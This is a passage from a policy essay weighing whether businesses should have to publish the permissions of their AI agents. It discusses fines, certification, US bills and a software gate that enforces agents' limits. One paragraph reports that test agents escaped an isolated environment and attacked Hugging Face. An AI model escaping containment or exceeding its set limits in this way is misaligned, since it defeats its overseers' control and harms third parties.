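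Public purchasing is a sensible place to start, because a government can refuse to buy from a supplier that won't answer its questions. AI Law Wiki's *United States State Legislation* lists a California executive order on AI procurement standards for state agencies. Suppliers that write a declaration for one public customer could reuse much of it for others. But the shop sells to the public, so this option would affect its refund agent only if the agent's supplier also sold to government.

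Certificates suit suppliers better than shops, because a platform with 5,000 business customers could spread the cost of an assessment among them, while a small shop would have to pay for its own and repeat it when the agent changed. An assessor who depends on repeat business may also be reluctant to fail anyone, so a regulator would need to recheck some assessments more carefully than New York City did.

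A legal duty is the only one of the five options that affects a business determined to publish nothing. Its effect depends heavily on whether the regulator finds false statements. Suppose the shop declares that staff decide large refunds but lets the agent decide them. This saves four hours of staff time a day, which at 20 euros an hour comes to 29,200 euros a year. If the regulator catches one such shop in 50 each year, the fine would have to exceed 1.46 million euros for the lie to lose money on average. If it catches one in five, a fine of 146,000 euros is enough. The calculation ignores fraud losses and damage to reputation, but it suggests a government should spend money on inspectors before it raises the fines.

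Heavy fines for honest mistakes would also encourage useless statements. A shop might write that "some refunds may involve human review", which is nearly impossible to disprove. Since most errors in privacy labels seem to be accidental, a regulator could warn businesses about a first mistake, give them a few weeks to correct it, and fine only those that lied or ignored the warning.

Exempting small businesses by number of employees would be a mistake, because a shop with three employees can run an agent that settles 1,000 claims a day. An exemption based on what the agent can do, such as one for agents that can pay out less than 1,000 euros a month, would match the potential harm more closely.

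### What governments were considering in 2026

Most US proposals in 2026 were about security, identity or liability, largely because of one incident. In July, OpenAI reported that agents it was testing had escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents carried out the attack, according to an investigation by the research organisation METR (cited in Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). A public declaration would probably not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI had not deployed the agents and they went beyond the limits it had set.

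The AI AGENT Act is the bill closest to a register of agents. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced it on the day OpenAI disclosed the attack. It covers agents that act for consumers on large online platforms, for example by shopping or posting for them. According to a summary of the draft from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would keep a register of trusted agents, and an agent would have to make clear to other websites that it had valid authorisation. Independent bodies certified by the FTC would check the companies that provide the agents, according to Paubox.

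The register would help the shop decide whether to trust a customer's agent, but it would not help the customer, because the shop's own agent acts for the shop. Nair (2026) points out in *Warner Drops the AI AGENT Act* that the bill also conflicts with the FTC's position that existing law is sufficient. Supporters can answer that existing law does not give websites a standard way to check whom an agent represents.

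Other bills would affect agents in different ways:

- The Stop Rogue AI Act would set national standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting down dangerous agents on government and corporate networks. IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) describes it as a bipartisan bill, from Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler.
- Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to make the operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*.
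- A Senate measure would have the FTC enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies, as reported by Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*.
- The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act would require AI-powered web crawlers to disclose their identity and purpose, according to MediaPost's *Bipartisan Bill Targets AI Stealth Bots* (2026).

Liability is the main alternative to compulsory disclosure. It gives companies a reason to control their agents without regulating what the companies publish, and it leaves them free to find the cheapest way to prevent harm. But it works best for large losses. Few customers would sue over a refused claim of 60 euros, and any who did would first have to discover that an agent had made a mistake, which a declaration could help them do.

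At state level, Virginia has passed a measure on independent verification organisations for AI, which might eventually check declarations.

The EU has moved towards lighter duties with its 2026 amendment to the AI Act, and Singapore relies on voluntary guidance. China has the most relevant experience with compulsory filing. Since 2022, it has required providers of recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion to file details with the national internet regulator, which publishes part of each filing. These filings describe the provider's algorithm, so a similar system for agents would also have to record the limits that each deployer sets.

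The Australian government funded *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report on agents that deal with one another across organisations. It examines cases where one organisation governs all the agents, where several organisations follow agreed rules, and where agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. The report identifies coordination gaps that neither individual organisations nor voluntary groups can close, but it makes no policy recommendations, so it supports government involvement in general more than it supports declarations.

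### Publishing permissions or enforcing them

The best argument against a compulsory declaration is that it would regulate documents when the danger comes from agents' actions. Erik P made this case in *Response to Consultation*, addressed to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. He compares an agent's payment with a withdrawal from another bank's cash machine. At the moment of the transaction, the machine pays out only after separate checks on the customer's identity, the account and the relationship between the banks. He argues that permission lists, testing and human oversight cannot replace such a check because they mostly apply before or after an agent acts.

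Erik P's rule is "no credential, no action". Software between the agent and its tools would block any important action unless it could verify who had authorised the action, that it was within the agent's limits, and who was responsible for it. The credential would stop working if anyone changed the agent's model or tools after approval. The software would also keep a signed receipt for each action it allowed or blocked. Erik P has filed patent applications on accountability for autonomous systems, so he may gain if regulators adopt this approach.

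Enforcing agents' limits has much better evidence behind it than publishing them. In Yu and colleagues' tests, a software gate prevented most of the agents' policy violations. No comparable experiment has shown that publishing an agent's limits makes it break fewer rules. If a government could impose only one requirement and wanted to prevent unauthorised payments, it should require the gate.

But a gate that works perfectly can still enforce a bad rule. Suppose the shop tells its agent to refuse any claim made more than seven days after delivery, and the software allows no exceptions. Every action is authorised and every receipt is in order, yet customers with good claims lose their money and may never learn that no person looked at their case. Enforcement protects the shop from its agent, but customers may also need protection from the shop, which requires someone outside it to know the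 rule.

The best argument for a duty to publish is that customers cannot inspect the settings of a shop's agent, the shop may have no commercial reason to reveal them, and writing a short summary takes only a few hours. Supporters can also blame the poor results of New York City's hiring audit law and the app stores' policies mainly on vague scope and weak checking, which a new law could improve. Opponents can reply that those measures also had sensible aims, and that a government unable to check 32 hiring audits properly is unlikely to check thousands of agents.

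Enforcement and publication also depend on each other. Erik P's own scheme requires a machine-readable list of the tools an agent may use and the conditions on each, so that software can check requests against it. Once a business has written that list, publishing a summary takes little extra work. A law could require software to enforce an agent's spending limit and the business to publish the same figure. An inspector could check both by asking the agent for a refund one cent above the published limit.
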